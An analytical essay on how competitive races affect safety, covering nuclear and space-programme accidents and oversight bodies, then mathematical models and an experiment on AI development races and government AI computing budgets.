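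The Hanford reactor had room for more uranium only because DuPont had installed extra fuel tubes, over the objections of scientists who, according to Atomic Archive, complained that the company was too cautious. In the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Control Room*, the Hanford veteran Roger Rohrbacher repeats a story that Fermi thought 1,500 tubes were enough and that Greenewalt took the matter to General Groves. The finished reactor had 2,004 tubes, a third more, according to the Department of Energy (2020). S. George Bankoff, who worked on the reactor, complained in *Notes on Hanford Reactor Start-Up* (2004) that well-known histories had skipped over or minimised what DuPont's engineers did.

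DuPont added the tubes to protect production, so they are not evidence of attention to safety. But they show that a programme in a great hurry could still build in a margin of error when an experienced contractor insisted. Hanford also had precautions purely for safety. The planners put reactors and chemical plants at least a mile apart and allowed nothing within four miles of the chemical plants, according to the same museum's *Hanford, WA*. If the electricity failed, the weight of a mass of rocks would drive oil through valves and push the control rods into the reactor.

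### Radiation limits and injuries

Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *75 years of science and technology* notes that American limits on radiation doses were nearly ten years old when the Manhattan Project began. Doctors had already seen workers who painted watch dials with radium fall ill and die. The limit was 0.1 roentgen a day, or about 30 a year, roughly six times what American rules now allow. The Chicago laboratory created a section to build detectors and monitor its workers.

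Stafford Warren, the Manhattan Project's medical chief, described medicine as subordinate to "winning the present war", according to the Nuclear Museum, and presented medical research partly as a way to strengthen the government's legal position. His relations with the Chicago laboratory's health staff were strained from their first meeting. A reader commenting on Wellerstein's *How to die at Los Alamos* (2015) quotes a memorandum of 26 July 1945 expressing concern that moving exposed workers to other jobs, though vital to their health, would make the rest suspicious.

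Conventional accidents killed far more people than radiation did. Between January 1943 and June 1945, 62 workers died at Oak Ridge and Hanford, 54 of them in construction, and 3,879 suffered disabling injuries. The Manhattan Project claimed that its injury rate was 62 percent below that of private industry. Wellerstein divides the deaths by the half million people who worked on the project and gets a risk of about one in ten thousand, but most of them stayed only briefly. Even if the project had employed its peak of 125,000 people for all 30 months, the risk would have been two in ten thousand per year worked.

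According to Wellerstein, a race might improve this kind of safety because accidents took up working time and so delayed the bomb. That reason doesn't apply to a cancer that appears twenty years later. The injury figures leave out such illnesses, and in 2025 a committee of the National Academies was still trying to find out which exposure records exist.

The two best-known radiation deaths at Los Alamos, those of Harry Daghlian and Louis Slotin, happened after Japan had surrendered, when neither man was racing anyone. Daghlian was stacking metal bricks by hand around a ball of plutonium on 21 August 1945 when he dropped one. Slotin's screwdriver slipped in a similar experiment with the same plutonium the following May. Los Alamos stopped doing such experiments by hand only after Slotin's death.

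### Castle Bravo

In March 1954, the American hydrogen bomb test Castle Bravo, at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific, exploded with the force of 15 million tons of TNT, three times as much as planned. The fuel contained lithium-6 and lithium-7, and the designers had assumed that only the lithium-6 would contribute to the explosion. But a fast neutron can also split lithium-7, which produces tritium, an excellent fusion fuel, and leaves a neutron free to cause further reactions. The lithium-7 supplied more energy than the lithium-6.

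Fallout reached inhabited islands, and the Americans evacuated more than 200 Marshall Islanders two or three days later. It also fell on the 23 crew of a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon*, one of whom died that September. The error in the physics surprised everyone, but forecasters had reported before the test that some of the winds were turning towards inhabited islands. The commanders could have waited for better weather but went ahead. They greatly enlarged the danger zone for later tests.

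Ord uses Bravo to question the ignition check, because the same laboratory had worked on the bomb for longer and with better data, and still made a large mistake. He thinks that when all humanity is at risk, the chance of such an error must be below 1 percent. The ignition check was more cautious, in that it deliberately overestimated the danger wherever there was doubt, while the Bravo designers were making a best estimate. But exaggerating the rate of a known reaction gives no protection against one that nobody has thought to include, and the mistake at Bikini came from neglecting a reaction.

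### Mayak and Kyshtym

Stalin wanted a bomb as soon as possible after Hiroshima, and the plutonium works at Mayak, in the Urals, had to make the plutonium for it. In January 1949 corroding fuel cans forced the first reactor to shut down, and the country had no uranium to replace its fuel. Igor Kurchatov, the scientific head of the programme, and his superiors chose to have workers salvage the uranium by hand, although this meant heavy doses of radiation. Kurchatov took part himself. Reactor workers received about 90 rem on average that year, three times the American wartime limit. Between 1949 and 1951 the works also poured most of its liquid waste into the river Techa, from which villagers drank. The authorities eventually moved about 7,500 of them.

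The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949. The worst accident at the Mayak works came eight years later, on 29 September 1957. An underground tank of radioactive waste, which generates its own heat, had lost its cooling. The tank's instruments were unreliable, and radiation made the cooling system very hard to repair. The waste dried out and exploded with the force of at least 70 tons of TNT, spreading contamination over thousands of square kilometres. The authorities evacuated more than 10,000 people over the next two years, most of them after months of exposure, and the number of cancers that followed is unknown.

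The danger behind the September 1957 accident at Mayak, named after the nearby town of Kyshtym, came from waste tanks and habits that the plant had acquired when speed mattered most, though no deadline was pressing by then. The ministry that set Mayak's production targets also controlled its safety, so no outsider could have ordered a halt. Engineers improved the cooling of the remaining tanks after the accident, but the government hid it until 1989, so nobody abroad could learn from it.

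### Windscale

Eleven days later a reactor caught fire at Windscale, on the coast of north-west England. Britain had built two reactors there to make plutonium, and air blew through their graphite cores and out of tall chimneys. In 1957 Harold Macmillan's government wanted a working hydrogen bomb before a test ban could prevent one, and hoped the bomb would persuade the Americans to share nuclear secrets again. The reactors therefore had to make tritium as well, in fuel cartridges with less protective metal around them.

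Neutrons gradually store energy in graphite, which the operators periodically released by heating the core. Earlier releases had been uneven, and some had needed a second heating. The thermometers were positioned for normal running rather than for this procedure, and there was no detailed manual. On 8 October the operators applied a second heating too soon. Two days later they found fuel burning. That night they feared that water would cause an explosion, but on 11 October they put the fire out by using water and cutting off the air.

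Officials banned milk from about 500 square kilometres of farmland. Nobody died immediately, but a reassessment fifty years later estimated that the accident had caused about 240 cases of cancer. Filters at the top of the chimneys probably prevented more. John Cockcroft, the head of Britain's atomic research centre, had insisted on them after construction of the chimneys had begun. Like DuPont's extra tubes, the filters seemed wasteful until they were needed, and the staff called them Cockcroft's Follies.

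William Penney, who led the British bomb work, completed an inquiry within weeks. It identified poor instruments, weak organisation and a mistake by the operators. Macmillan published only a summary that put more of the blame on the staff, because he feared the full report would damage his talks with Washington. The full report came out in 1988. Only managers responsible for production had been able to stop the reactor. Britain closed both reactors and in 1959 passed a law that led to a nuclear inspectorate, though the law exempted the state's own atomic authority.

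Windscale fits a simple story about racing badly, because Macmillan's government was trying to impress an ally. His deadline was diplomatic.

### Three disasters in rocketry

In October 1960 the Soviet Union was rushing to replace the R-7 missile with the R-16. Marshal Mitrofan Nedelin, who commanded the rocket forces, wanted a launch before the anniversary of the Revolution on 7 November. On 23 October the fuelled rocket developed a leak and electrical faults. Draining it was the safe course but would have meant weeks of delay, because the corrosive propellants ruined its parts. Nedelin, who chaired the commission that could have ordered this, instead had the engineers repair the rocket while it was still fuelled, and sat on a chair a few metres away to encourage them. The next day a switch fired the second-stage engine on the pad, igniting the full first stage directly below.

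Nedelin died with at least 74 others, and some counts reach 126. Leonid Brezhnev led a secret inquiry, and nobody was punished, on the grounds that the guilty had already died. New rules kept unnecessary people away from fuelled rockets. The attempt to save a few weeks delayed the R-16 by more than three months, and it flew in February 1961.

NASA planned to fly the first Apollo crew in February 1967. On 27 January, Gus Grissom, Ed White and Roger Chaffee were rehearsing the countdown in a sealed capsule on top of the rocket. Because the rocket had no fuel in it, NASA did not class the test as hazardous. But the cabin was filled with pure oxygen at slightly more than atmospheric pressure, in which many ordinary materials burn fiercely. The hatch opened inwards and took at least 90 seconds to remove. A fire started, probably in the wiring, and the three men died within minutes.

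The previous autumn Hilliard Paige, an executive at General Electric, had written to the spacecraft's manager, Joseph Shea, about the danger of fire. Shea thought NASA had enough margin to prevent a fire, though he admitted that one would be serious. Earlier American capsules had also used pure oxygen without burning, which made the risk look smaller than it was. Shea and his superiors could have stopped the test, but they were also responsible for the schedule. NASA ran the inquiry itself, under the head of one of its research centres, but published a severe report. Engineers replaced the hatch, removed flammable materials and changed the cabin air used on the ground. Congress created an outside safety panel. Astronauts did not fly again for 20 months, and NASA still reached the Moon before its deadline.

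Valentin Bondarenko, a Soviet cosmonaut trainee, died after a fire in an oxygen-rich chamber in March 1961. The Soviet Union kept his death secret until 1986. The news probably would not have saved Grissom's crew, because American engineers already had enough oxygen fires of their own to learn from, but rivals who hide their accidents cannot warn each other.

Soyuz 1 took off on 23 April 1967, three months after the Apollo fire. Soviet leaders had not launched a crew for two years and wanted a spectacular docking of two spacecraft in time for May Day. All three uncrewed tests of the new craft had failed, one with an explosion on the launch pad, but the state commission approved the flight despite these warnings. After a solar panel failed to open, the commission cancelled the launch of the second spacecraft. The cosmonaut, Vladimir Komarov, died the next day when his parachute did not open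 properly. Inspectors found the same defect in the second craft, so the cancellation probably saved its three-man crew. Soviet crews stayed on the ground for 18 months while engineers redesigned and tested the parachute system. A popular story that engineers listed 203 faults before the flight rests on one man's recollections.

### Reactors larger than any in operation

In the early 1960s the largest American nuclear power stations produced around 200 megawatts of electricity. General Electric and Westinghouse, competing for the market, lost money selling complete plants at fixed prices. They expected bigger plants to produce cheaper electricity, and nobody yet had experience that showed otherwise. Utilities ordered a plant of over 500 megawatts in 1963 and several of more than 1,000 by 1966, before any plant of intermediate size had run.

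The Atomic Energy Commission, which licensed the plants, had allowed them closer to towns than Hanford-style distances would permit because each one sat inside a containment, a strong airtight building that was assumed to hold even if everything inside it failed. Larger reactors undermined that assumption. A reactor keeps producing heat after it shuts down, because the fragments of split atoms go on decaying. This heat starts at about 7 percent of full power and falls to about 1 percent within hours. At that point a 1,000-megawatt plant, which produces around 3,000 megawatts of heat at full power, still has some 30 megawatts to dispose of, compared with 6 for a 200-megawatt plant. Enlarging the building in proportion does not solve the problem, because five times the volume gives only about three times the surface through which heat can escape.

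In 1966 the Commission's independent advisers warned that if a pipe broke and the core of a large reactor lost its water, the fuel could melt through the steel vessel and then breach the containment. A task force under William Ergen concluded the next year that nobody could guarantee the containment would hold after a full meltdown, so safety depended on preventing one. The containment was no longer a separate last defence, because it would work only if the emergency cooling first flooded the core with water.

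Nobody had tested emergency cooling at full size. In 1970 and 1971 engineers in Idaho tried it on a model reactor only about nine inches across, and steam blew most of the emergency water out before it reached the core. The model was too crude to prove that a real system would fail, but it was the best evidence available. The Commission issued interim rules and held hearings on them from January 1972. Scientists from its own laboratories testified that they were less confident in emergency cooling than the Commission was, and that the Commission had moved money from this research to the breeder reactor. The final rules, issued in December 1973, were somewhat stricter than the interim ones.

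The dispute exposed a conflict of interest at the Atomic Energy Commission, which a 1954 law required both to promote nuclear power and to regulate it. In 1965 the Commission's experts estimated that the worst accident at a large reactor might kill 45,000 people. An earlier published study of a smaller reactor had put the figure at 3,400. The Commission withheld the new estimate until 1973. In October 1974 Congress abolished the Commission, giving regulation to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission and development to another agency. The oil crisis contributed to this decision, because President Nixon also wanted a single agency for energy research.

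Later evidence was more favorable to the engineers. Tests in a larger reactor, starting in 1978, showed that emergency cooling worked better than the rules assumed. At Three Mile Island in 1979, about half of a large core melted, but the containment held. The critics had been right that the Commission was licensing plants on too little evidence, although the plants turned out to be safer than the critics feared. The competition here was commercial, which suggests that scaling can get ahead of testing without a race between states.

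### Accidents without a rival

Three American accidents happened without evident foreign competition. In January 1961 an explosion killed three men at SL-1, a small army reactor in Idaho, after one of them pulled the central control rod out too far by hand. The Atomic Energy Commission's *A Summary of Industrial Accidents in USAEC Facilities* lists a 1952 accident in which someone also pulled out a central rod by hand. The space shuttle *Challenger* broke up in 1986 after managers overruled engineers who had warned about cold weather. *Columbia* broke up in 2003 after managers had grown used to foam striking the shuttle during launch.

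The table below sets these beside the earlier disasters. A known danger is one that people in the programme had noticed beforehand.

| Accident | Foreign rival in view | Date to meet | Danger known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Castle Bravo, 1954 | Yes | Test schedule | Wind yes, yield no |
| Kyshtym, 1957 | Mainly when built | No | Yes |
| Windscale, 1957 | No, an ally | Expected test ban | Partly |
| Nedelin, 1960 | Yes | Anniversary | Yes |
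| SL-1, 1961 | No | No | Yes, rods had been sticking |
| Apollo 1, 1967 | Yes | End of the decade | Yes |
| Soyuz 1, 1967 | Yes | May Day | Yes |
| *Challenger*, 1986 | No | Flight schedule | Yes |
| *Columbia*, 2003 | No | Space station schedule | Yes |

New technology alone explains few of these accidents. Only the Bravo explosion resulted mainly from physics that nobody understood, though Windscale partly did. In the other cases, somebody already knew about the danger and the managers carried on. Haste is a better explanation, but *Challenger* and *Columbia* show that an organisation can create haste with an ordinary timetable. A rival seems to matter mostly because it gives leaders a deadline they are unwilling to move.

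The table lists only accidents, so it cannot show whether racing makes them more frequent. The Commission's injury statistics come closer to showing this. Its plants had 1.71 injuries per million hours worked in 1960, their lowest rate ever, at the height of the supposed missile gap. From 1943 to 1960 the American atomic programme had 219 deaths, only three of them from radiation. Those totals are incomplete in the same way as the wartime ones. The Commission left out one death from leukaemia because the victim's exposure had begun before the programme did. Even so, an arms race evidently did not stop managers from reducing falls, burns and electrocutions.

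### Who could stop the work

In all nine accidents, no one outside the programme's chain of command had the power to halt the work. But the same was true of the ignition check and the Hanford reactor, which ended well, so the pattern is weak evidence that the lack of an outside authority caused the accidents. Better evidence comes from cases where an outside body existed or where a programme created one.

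In 1956 the Atomic Energy Commission's safety advisers reported that they did not know enough to call a proposed breeder reactor near Detroit safe. The Commission licensed its construction anyway and tried to keep the advice private. Congress responded by making such reports public, but the advisers still could not block a licence. In October 1966 a loose piece of metal blocked the flow of coolant and some of the reactor's fuel melted, though nobody was hurt.

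After the submarine *Thresher* sank in April 1963 with 129 men aboard, the US Navy set up SUBSAFE, a programme that bars a submarine from diving without limits until a separate safety authority has certified its hull and critical systems. The navy introduced the programme during the Cold War, when it was building missile submarines as fast as it could. It had lost 16 submarines to causes other than combat between 1915 and 1963. It has lost one since, the *Scorpion* in 1968, which had not been fully certified. Newer designs must account for some of the improvement.

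A program can also stay safe without a separate safety authority. Admiral Hyman Rickover controlled both the schedule and the safety of the US Navy's reactors for three decades, and his submarines never had a fatal reactor accident. The Soviet navy, in the same race with similar technology, hurried its first nuclear missile submarine, K-19, into service. In July 1961 one of its reactors lost cooling, and eight of the crew died within weeks. Rickover's record depended on an unusually strict engineer staying in the job for decades, which a government can't count on when it designs an institution.

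### Gambles that nobody investigated

Investigators look for schedule pressure after a disaster and almost never after a success. In August 1968 NASA managers decided that the next Saturn V would carry the Apollo 8 crew around the Moon, although the previous one had lost two engines. The lunar lander was late, and intelligence reports suggested that the Soviets might soon send a crew around the Moon. The decision was not reckless, because engineers had studied the failures and tested their repairs on the ground, but it left the crew with a single engine to bring them home from lunar orbit. That engine worked, so no board of inquiry was convened. If it had failed, a board could easily have found a deadline, a rival and a set of warnings.

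## What race models and experiments say about safety

In a mathematical model or laboratory game, researchers can change one feature of a race, such as how close the rival is, and keep everything else the same. They can't do this with a real race, for example by rerunning the Moon race without the Soviet Union to see whether NASA would have taken more care. But the results depend heavily on the rules researchers choose, so the rules deserve as much attention as the results.

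### When safety costs speed

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) model several teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has an ability c and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest value of c − s finishes first, so every precaution slows a team down. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

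A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI works and 0 if anyone's AI causes a disaster. If a rival's AI works, the payoff is 1 − e, where e is "enmity", or how much a team minds losing. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 losing is as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices where no team can do better by changing only its own choice.

Suppose two teams know each other's abilities and the leader is ahead by d. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower can finish first only by choosing a safety level below s − d. The follower's expected payoff would then be just under s − d, the chance that its own AI works. If it lets the leader win, its expected payoff is (1 − e)s. Overtaking pays when s − d is greater than (1 − e)s, which simplifies to s greater than d/e. The leader therefore picks the highest level of safety that gives the follower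 no reason to overtake:

s = d/e, or 1 if d is at least as large as e.

With a lead of 0.2 and e = 1, the leader's safety is 0.2 and the chance of disaster is 80 percent. If e falls to 0.5, safety rises to 0.4 and the chance of disaster falls to 60 percent.

Racing leaves both teams worse off in this second case. If both took every precaution, the leader would still win, and payoffs would rise from 0.4 to 1 for the leader and from 0.2 to 0.5 for the follower. But the follower could then win by cutting its safety to just under 0.8, which would raise its expected payoff to almost 0.8. An agreement to take every precaution would therefore need some way to stop the follower from breaking it.

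*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) proposes making losing less painful by having every firm pledge to give away part of any enormous profits from AI. If firms pledge half, and regard money going to good causes as half as bad as a disaster, the pledge cuts enmity from 1 to about 0.67 in the paper's model. With a lead of 0.2, the chance of disaster then falls from 80 to 70 percent. The winner would have to keep its promise, which is doubtful if winning makes it powerful enough to ignore the courts. Such a pledge would be even harder for states, because they can't easily give away half of a military advantage.

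### More teams and more information

Armstrong and colleagues also calculate the average danger when each team's ability is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and a maximum, μ. A large μ means that ability matters more than cutting corners. The average gap between the best two of n teams is μ/(n + 1), so it shrinks as teams are added. When every team knows the others' abilities, a smaller gap means the leader must give up more safety to stay ahead.

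If no team knows even its own ability, they all choose the same safety level, s. Cutting safety by a small amount ε raises a team's chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e. But the team already had a 1/n chance of winning, and if it would have won anyway, the cut raises its chance of disaster by ε. The gain and loss balance when s = μ/(en), again with a maximum of 1.

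With e = 1 and μ = 2, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's ability | 0% | 60.0% |
| Only its own ability | 33.3% | 66.7% |
| Everyone's ability | 41.7% | 67.2% |

More teams and more knowledge both make this race more dangerous, but each result has exceptions. When e is 0.5, μ is 4 and teams know only their own ability, the chance of disaster is 4.0 percent with five teams and 4.7 percent with two. Only teams of low ability cut corners in that case, and the most able of five teams rarely has low ability. When e and μ are both 0.5, the chance of disaster with two teams is 67 percent if they know both abilities and 78 percent if each knows only its own. The race is never more dangerous when teams know no one's ability, including their own, than when they know their own or everyone's.

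This is a poor reason for a government to avoid finding out about its rival. The averages include cases in which the leader learns that its lead is large and can take every precaution. The formula for two teams also gives a rough idea of how much an exaggerated fear of the rival could raise the risk. If e = 1 and the leader is ahead by 0.6 but believes its lead is only 0.2, it will choose a safety level of 0.2 when its actual lead would have allowed 0.6. It then accepts an 80 percent chance of disaster instead of 40 percent.

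### Rivals who can wait

Teams in this model choose once and cannot respond to each other afterwards. In *Safety Not Guaranteed* (2022), Stafford, Trager and Dafoe study two states that can deploy a risky technology now or wait until they understand it better. Each state's knowledge grows by chance, so the one behind may catch up. Deploying a more powerful version improves a state's chances of winning but also raises the risk of a disaster that would hurt both.

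The state that is behind waits if the two are only moderately hostile or if it is far less capable. But a hostile state that is not too far behind may gamble on a technology it barely understands, because it has little other chance of winning. If it catches up, the danger falls because it can get the same performance more safely. Armstrong and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion about close races because, in their model, being behind makes a team slower but doesn't make its AI harder to control.

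Stafford and colleagues also find that safety research can backfire. Suppose deploying a weapon has a 30 percent chance of causing a disaster, and both states consider that too dangerous. If researchers cut the chance to 15 percent and one state then deploys the weapon, the chance of disaster rises from zero to 15 percent. Once states are already using the most powerful version, further improvements do reduce the danger. Very hostile states are the most likely to use that version, so safety research is less likely to backfire between them than between moderate rivals.

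In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that can change speed at any moment. Safety knowledge advances steadily at a fraction g of the firms' top speed. A disaster that would end both firms' profits is possible only if the more advanced firm exceeds the level that safety knowledge can handle. The further it goes past that level, the higher the probability of disaster per year.

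The firms have to weigh faster growth against the danger. If two equal firms race, their profits grow at a rate k. If they keep pace with safety knowledge, profits grow at only g × k, but there is no danger. In the simplest version, where the danger is a constant λ per year whenever the firms are above the safe level, they do better by pacing themselves if

λ > (1 − g)k.

If racing makes profits grow by 4 percent a year and safety advances at half the firms' top speed, both firms do better by pacing than by racing when the danger exceeds 2 percent a year.

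A shared benefit isn't always enough, because each firm might still gain by pulling ahead. Fudenberg and Koh compare constant racing with pacing, in which the leader pauses when it gets too far above the safe level. Only racing is stable when the danger is low. When the danger is high, only pacing is stable, and the firms slow down without a government order. In between, both are stable, so each firm's behaviour depends on what it expects the other to do. Faster safety research favours pacing, but racing remains possible even when that research advances almost as fast as the firms can race.

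In this model, information about rivals can support restraint. If firms can hide new capabilities for some time before deploying them, a firm that cheats can build a larger lead before its rival responds, so restraint is harder to maintain. In the earlier model, knowing that a rival was close could only make a team less careful, because the teams had no later chance to reward restraint or punish a breach. Governments that want to pace themselves need to observe each other. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might apply to the United States and China, though the players in their model care only about profits. Players who also cared about the damage to everyone else would find restraint easier.

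### Racing towards an expected loss

A firm may keep racing even when it expects building the technology to leave it worse off. Suppose success is worth 50 to the winner, a catastrophe is worth −100 to everyone, and whoever builds the AI has a 40 percent chance of causing one. Building it is worth 0.6 × 50 − 0.4 × 100, or −10, so a firm with no rivals would not build it. But if a rival is going to build it, staying out is worth −40, while entering with an even chance of winning is worth −25.

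In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) find this outcome once the number of firms passes a critical level. As more firms enter, the industry puts a larger share of its resources into speed and a smaller share into safety. In a summary by the University of Chicago's public policy school (UChicago Harris, 2026), Dziuda explains why firms would race for something with a negative expected value: "Because other firms are racing." Tan uses a similar model in *The Suicide Region* to explain why the United States and China are speeding up investment in AI even as they acknowledge that it might cause a catastrophe.

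Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that giving each firm more resources always brings the technology sooner. When there are few firms, it can also make the technology safer, because each can put more into both speed and safety. A cautious public project can help too, if it gives the world a safer route to the technology and encourages private firms to slow down. A state that enters the race to win would not have the same effect, so the benefit of a national AI programme depends on whether rivals believe it is cautious.

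### Eighteen months or sixty-nine

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, builds a numerical model of a race between three AI companies. The race covers a critical period that begins when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each company decides how much of its compute to use for making models more capable. A fixed share goes to safety research, and the rest is used to serve customers. A catastrophe at one company destroys the future profits of all three.

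| | Three companies racing | One rule for all three |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the critical period, 5% of compute on safety | 18 months | 69 months |
| Chance of catastrophe, 5% on safety | 75% | 5.8% |
| Chance of catastrophe, 25% on safety | 53.6% | 4.1% |

The rule is the common research share that gives the companies the highest joint payoff. To see why they don't choose it on their own, consider how much danger one more month of delay has to remove before it is worthwhile. For the three companies together, the only cost of delay is a discount rate of 0.25 percent a month, so a month is worthwhile if it cuts the accumulated danger by that much. A racing company bears only a third of the danger that its own speed adds. It also loses ground in the contest for a commercial prize. Its threshold is

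Nr + κ(N − 1)π,

where N is the number of companies, r is the monthly discount rate, κ is how strongly an early finish improves the odds of winning, and π is the prize's share of the industry's total value. With Gan's numbers, that is 3 × 0.25 percent plus 7.5 percent, or about 8.3 percent. A racing company therefore turns down delays that would make all three better off.

Gan took the 18 months and 75 percent from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, then chose κ so that racing companies would spend half their compute on capability research. Only the 69 months and the 5.8 percent are results of the calculation. Gan's rule cuts the share of compute for capability research from 50 percent to 0.06 percent, which is close to a halt. The companies' payoff leaves out what customers would lose by waiting, so the rule is not necessarily the best one for society.

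Slowing down helps in this model only because safety researchers keep learning in the meantime. If they learned nothing, a slower race would add months of exposure to dangerous systems, and companies would not slow down, whether they were racing or following the common rule.

Some of Gan's results hold under large changes to the inputs. If the critical period lasts 36 months at full speed, the common rule lengthens it to 84 months and cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 4 percent. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is only 25 percent, the rule cuts it to 3.8 percent. Racing is faster and more dangerous than the common rule in every numerical case Gan tabulates.

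The importance of the commercial prize is less certain. Removing the contest for the prize closes 91 percent of the gap between racing and the rule if the chance of catastrophe is 75 percent, but 69 percent if the chance is 25 percent. These figures come from removing the contest first and then making each company bear the full danger it creates. Averaged over both orders, they fall to 65 and 44 percent. The calibration fails if the critical period is shorter than about 13 months or the chance of catastrophe is below about 12 percent, because no value of κ then makes racing companies spend half their compute on research.

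If one company alone slows to the common rule's pace, the others cut their research share only from 50 to 35 percent. The chance of catastrophe falls to 57 percent, a drop about a quarter as large as when the rule binds everyone. If companies are required to raise their safety share to 25 percent but their speed is not limited, those racing put all their remaining compute into capability research. Gan therefore expects the safety audits in a White House accord of September 2026 to leave the race as fast as before.

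Like Stafford and colleagues, Gan finds that racers offset part of any safety gain by taking more risk. Gan also finds that publishing every capability discovery immediately would slow the companies to the pace they would keep under the common rule, because none of them could get ahead. In practice, publication comes with delays and would also help foreign competitors.

### An experiment with paid volunteers

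Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, recruited volunteers online, matched them in pairs and told them to act as companies racing to develop a technology. In each round, each player chose a safe move, which advanced them 1 step, or an unsafe one, which advanced them 1.5 steps and immediately paid more. After the fifth round, every round had a 20 percent chance of being the last.

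The player who had gone further won 100 units of experimental money, worth £2, and tied players split the prize. But a winner who had made unsafe moves might suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of unsafe moves multiplied by a cap, which was 10, 60 or 90 percent depending on the group. Under the 60 percent cap, a player who made half of all moves unsafe had a 30 percent chance of a setback.

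Fernández Domingos and Han had registered two main predictions in advance. They expected people to play more safely under the 90 percent cap than under the 60 percent cap, and expected people's general appetite for risk, measured with a separate gambling task, to predict unsafe play. Neither prediction held. From the second round on, players in both groups chose the unsafe move 56 percent of the time.

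The higher cap may have made so little difference because the prize rules strongly reward being slightly less careful than a careful rival. In a game of nine rounds, the average length, two players who always play safe tie and earn 59 units each. If one of them makes a single unsafe move, that player wins and earns 110.4 units unless a setback follows. Even under the 90 percent cap, one unsafe move in nine brings only a 10 percent chance of a setback, so the expected reward is about 99 units.

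Players in the 10 percent group chose the unsafe move 64 percent of the time, significantly more than in the other two groups (p = 0.027 and p = 0.016). But Fernández Domingos and Han added this group after seeing the earlier results. South Africans also made up 69 percent of it, compared with 23 percent of the 60 percent group. The differences between groups were not significant in their main analysis, which adjusted for nationality.

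That analysis covered 338 participants and looked for patterns that Fernández Domingos and Han had not predicted. The clearest was that players were more likely to choose the unsafe move after their rival had done so. For a player who had just played safe and held an average position in the race, the odds of an unsafe choice were about 1.8 times as high after a rival's unsafe move (coefficient 0.607, p = 0.002). If the chance of playing unsafe were otherwise 50 percent, it would be about 65 percent. In a different statistical model, closer to the registered one, the coefficient fell to 0.282 (p = 0.057).

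The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just played safe, those further ahead were less likely to play unsafe (coefficient −0.296 per step of lead, p = 0.048). Without an adjustment for the player's first move, the coefficient was −0.238 and no longer significant (p = 0.113). But among players who had just played unsafe against a safe rival, those further ahead were slightly more likely to play unsafe again.

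These patterns don't establish causes, because each player's move was partly a response to what had happened before. The experiment also had no group without a rival, so it cannot show that competition made people less careful. And a setback in the experiment hurt only the winner who had taken the risk, whereas a disaster in the race models hurts everyone.

### Simulation games

Role-playing games give players more realistic choices. In Intelligence Rising, players act as governments and AI companies and can negotiate, keep secrets and break promises as the technology advances. A government player might agree to a pause and then find that a company in the same country has ignored it.

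A game like this can reveal a possibility that nobody had planned for, such as two sides reading the same announcement in opposite ways, but it is much less useful for estimating how likely that possibility is. The players, events and facilitator's decisions differ from one session to the next, and people may take risks in a game that they would never take in office. If a session ends in disaster, nobody can tell whether the cause was the rivalry, one reckless player or the facilitator's choice of crisis.

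Organisers could learn more by running the same scenario many times and changing one rule in randomly chosen sessions. For instance, they might let players in half the sessions inspect their rivals' progress. Each session would still count as a single result, however many players it had, because the players influence each other. A fair comparison might therefore need dozens of sessions.

### From volunteers and firms to states

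The models and the experiment agree most closely on how rivals respond to each other. In the models, when one side rushes, the other can lose more by being cautious. In the experiment, volunteers tended to answer a rival's unsafe move with one of their own. This supports the models only modestly, because it comes from an unplanned analysis of a single experiment whose rules already rewarded that response.

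The experiment only partly supports the idea that greater danger makes people more careful. People were more careful under a 60 percent cap than under a 10 percent cap, but no more careful under a 90 percent cap. The experiment cannot settle whether a close race is safer than an uneven one, because its results on falling behind depend on how the data are analyzed. It also did not vary the number of competitors or how much they minded losing.

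In most of the models, more competitors make a race more dangerous, but these results are not independent evidence, because every model is built on the assumption that safety slows development or that waiting makes the technology safer. That is reasonable for many precautions, but others save time, as DuPont's spare fuel tubes did at Hanford and as preventing an injury that would stop work does. A model that included such precautions would predict less corner-cutting.

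States also differ from the players in these races. Gan's three companies are identical, while the United States and the Soviet Union had different amounts of money and different ideas about what they were racing for. A volunteer chooses alone, but a state's decision involves many people who want different things, and the official who gains from speed may not suffer from an accident. None of the players has a safety inspector, a finance ministry or a contractor who can refuse to go on, so the models and the experiment can't show which institutions protect safety in a race.

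Race models and experiments also leave out the mistake that mattered most in the 1940s and 1950s, preparing for a rival who was not really racing. Players may be unsure how able their opponents are, but they know they are competing. Researchers could test for this mistake cheaply by pairing some volunteers with an opponent who isn't trying to win, and letting them pay a small fee to find out whether their opponent is competing.

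## How much governments now stake on AI computing

Governments announce AI computing programmes long before they pay for them, whereas in a race model each player chooses an amount and then spends it. The announced totals can mix approved budgets with requests that the legislature may refuse, donations from companies, and equipment and data the state already owns. To compare these programmes with the atomic bomb project or Apollo, one has to separate these items and then find out which machines are running and who owns them.

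### The Genesis Mission's $5 billion

In November 2025, President Trump signed an executive order creating the Genesis Mission, an effort led by the Department of Energy to speed up scientific research with AI. Scientific American reported that it had no defined budget at the time. The following July, the White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026) listed contributions from more than 15 agencies, including datasets and research facilities as well as awards.

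Only part of the $5 billion is easy to trace. *The Week of July 27, 2026* (2026), a newsletter from the American Institute of Physics, lists over $250 million for Energy Department research awards and over $100 million from NASA over the next few years. The Defense Department expected to commit over $200 million from its 2026 budget and over $1.3 billion from its 2027 budget. These items come to about $1.85 billion, and 70 percent of that was to come from the 2027 defence budget, which Congress had not yet passed.

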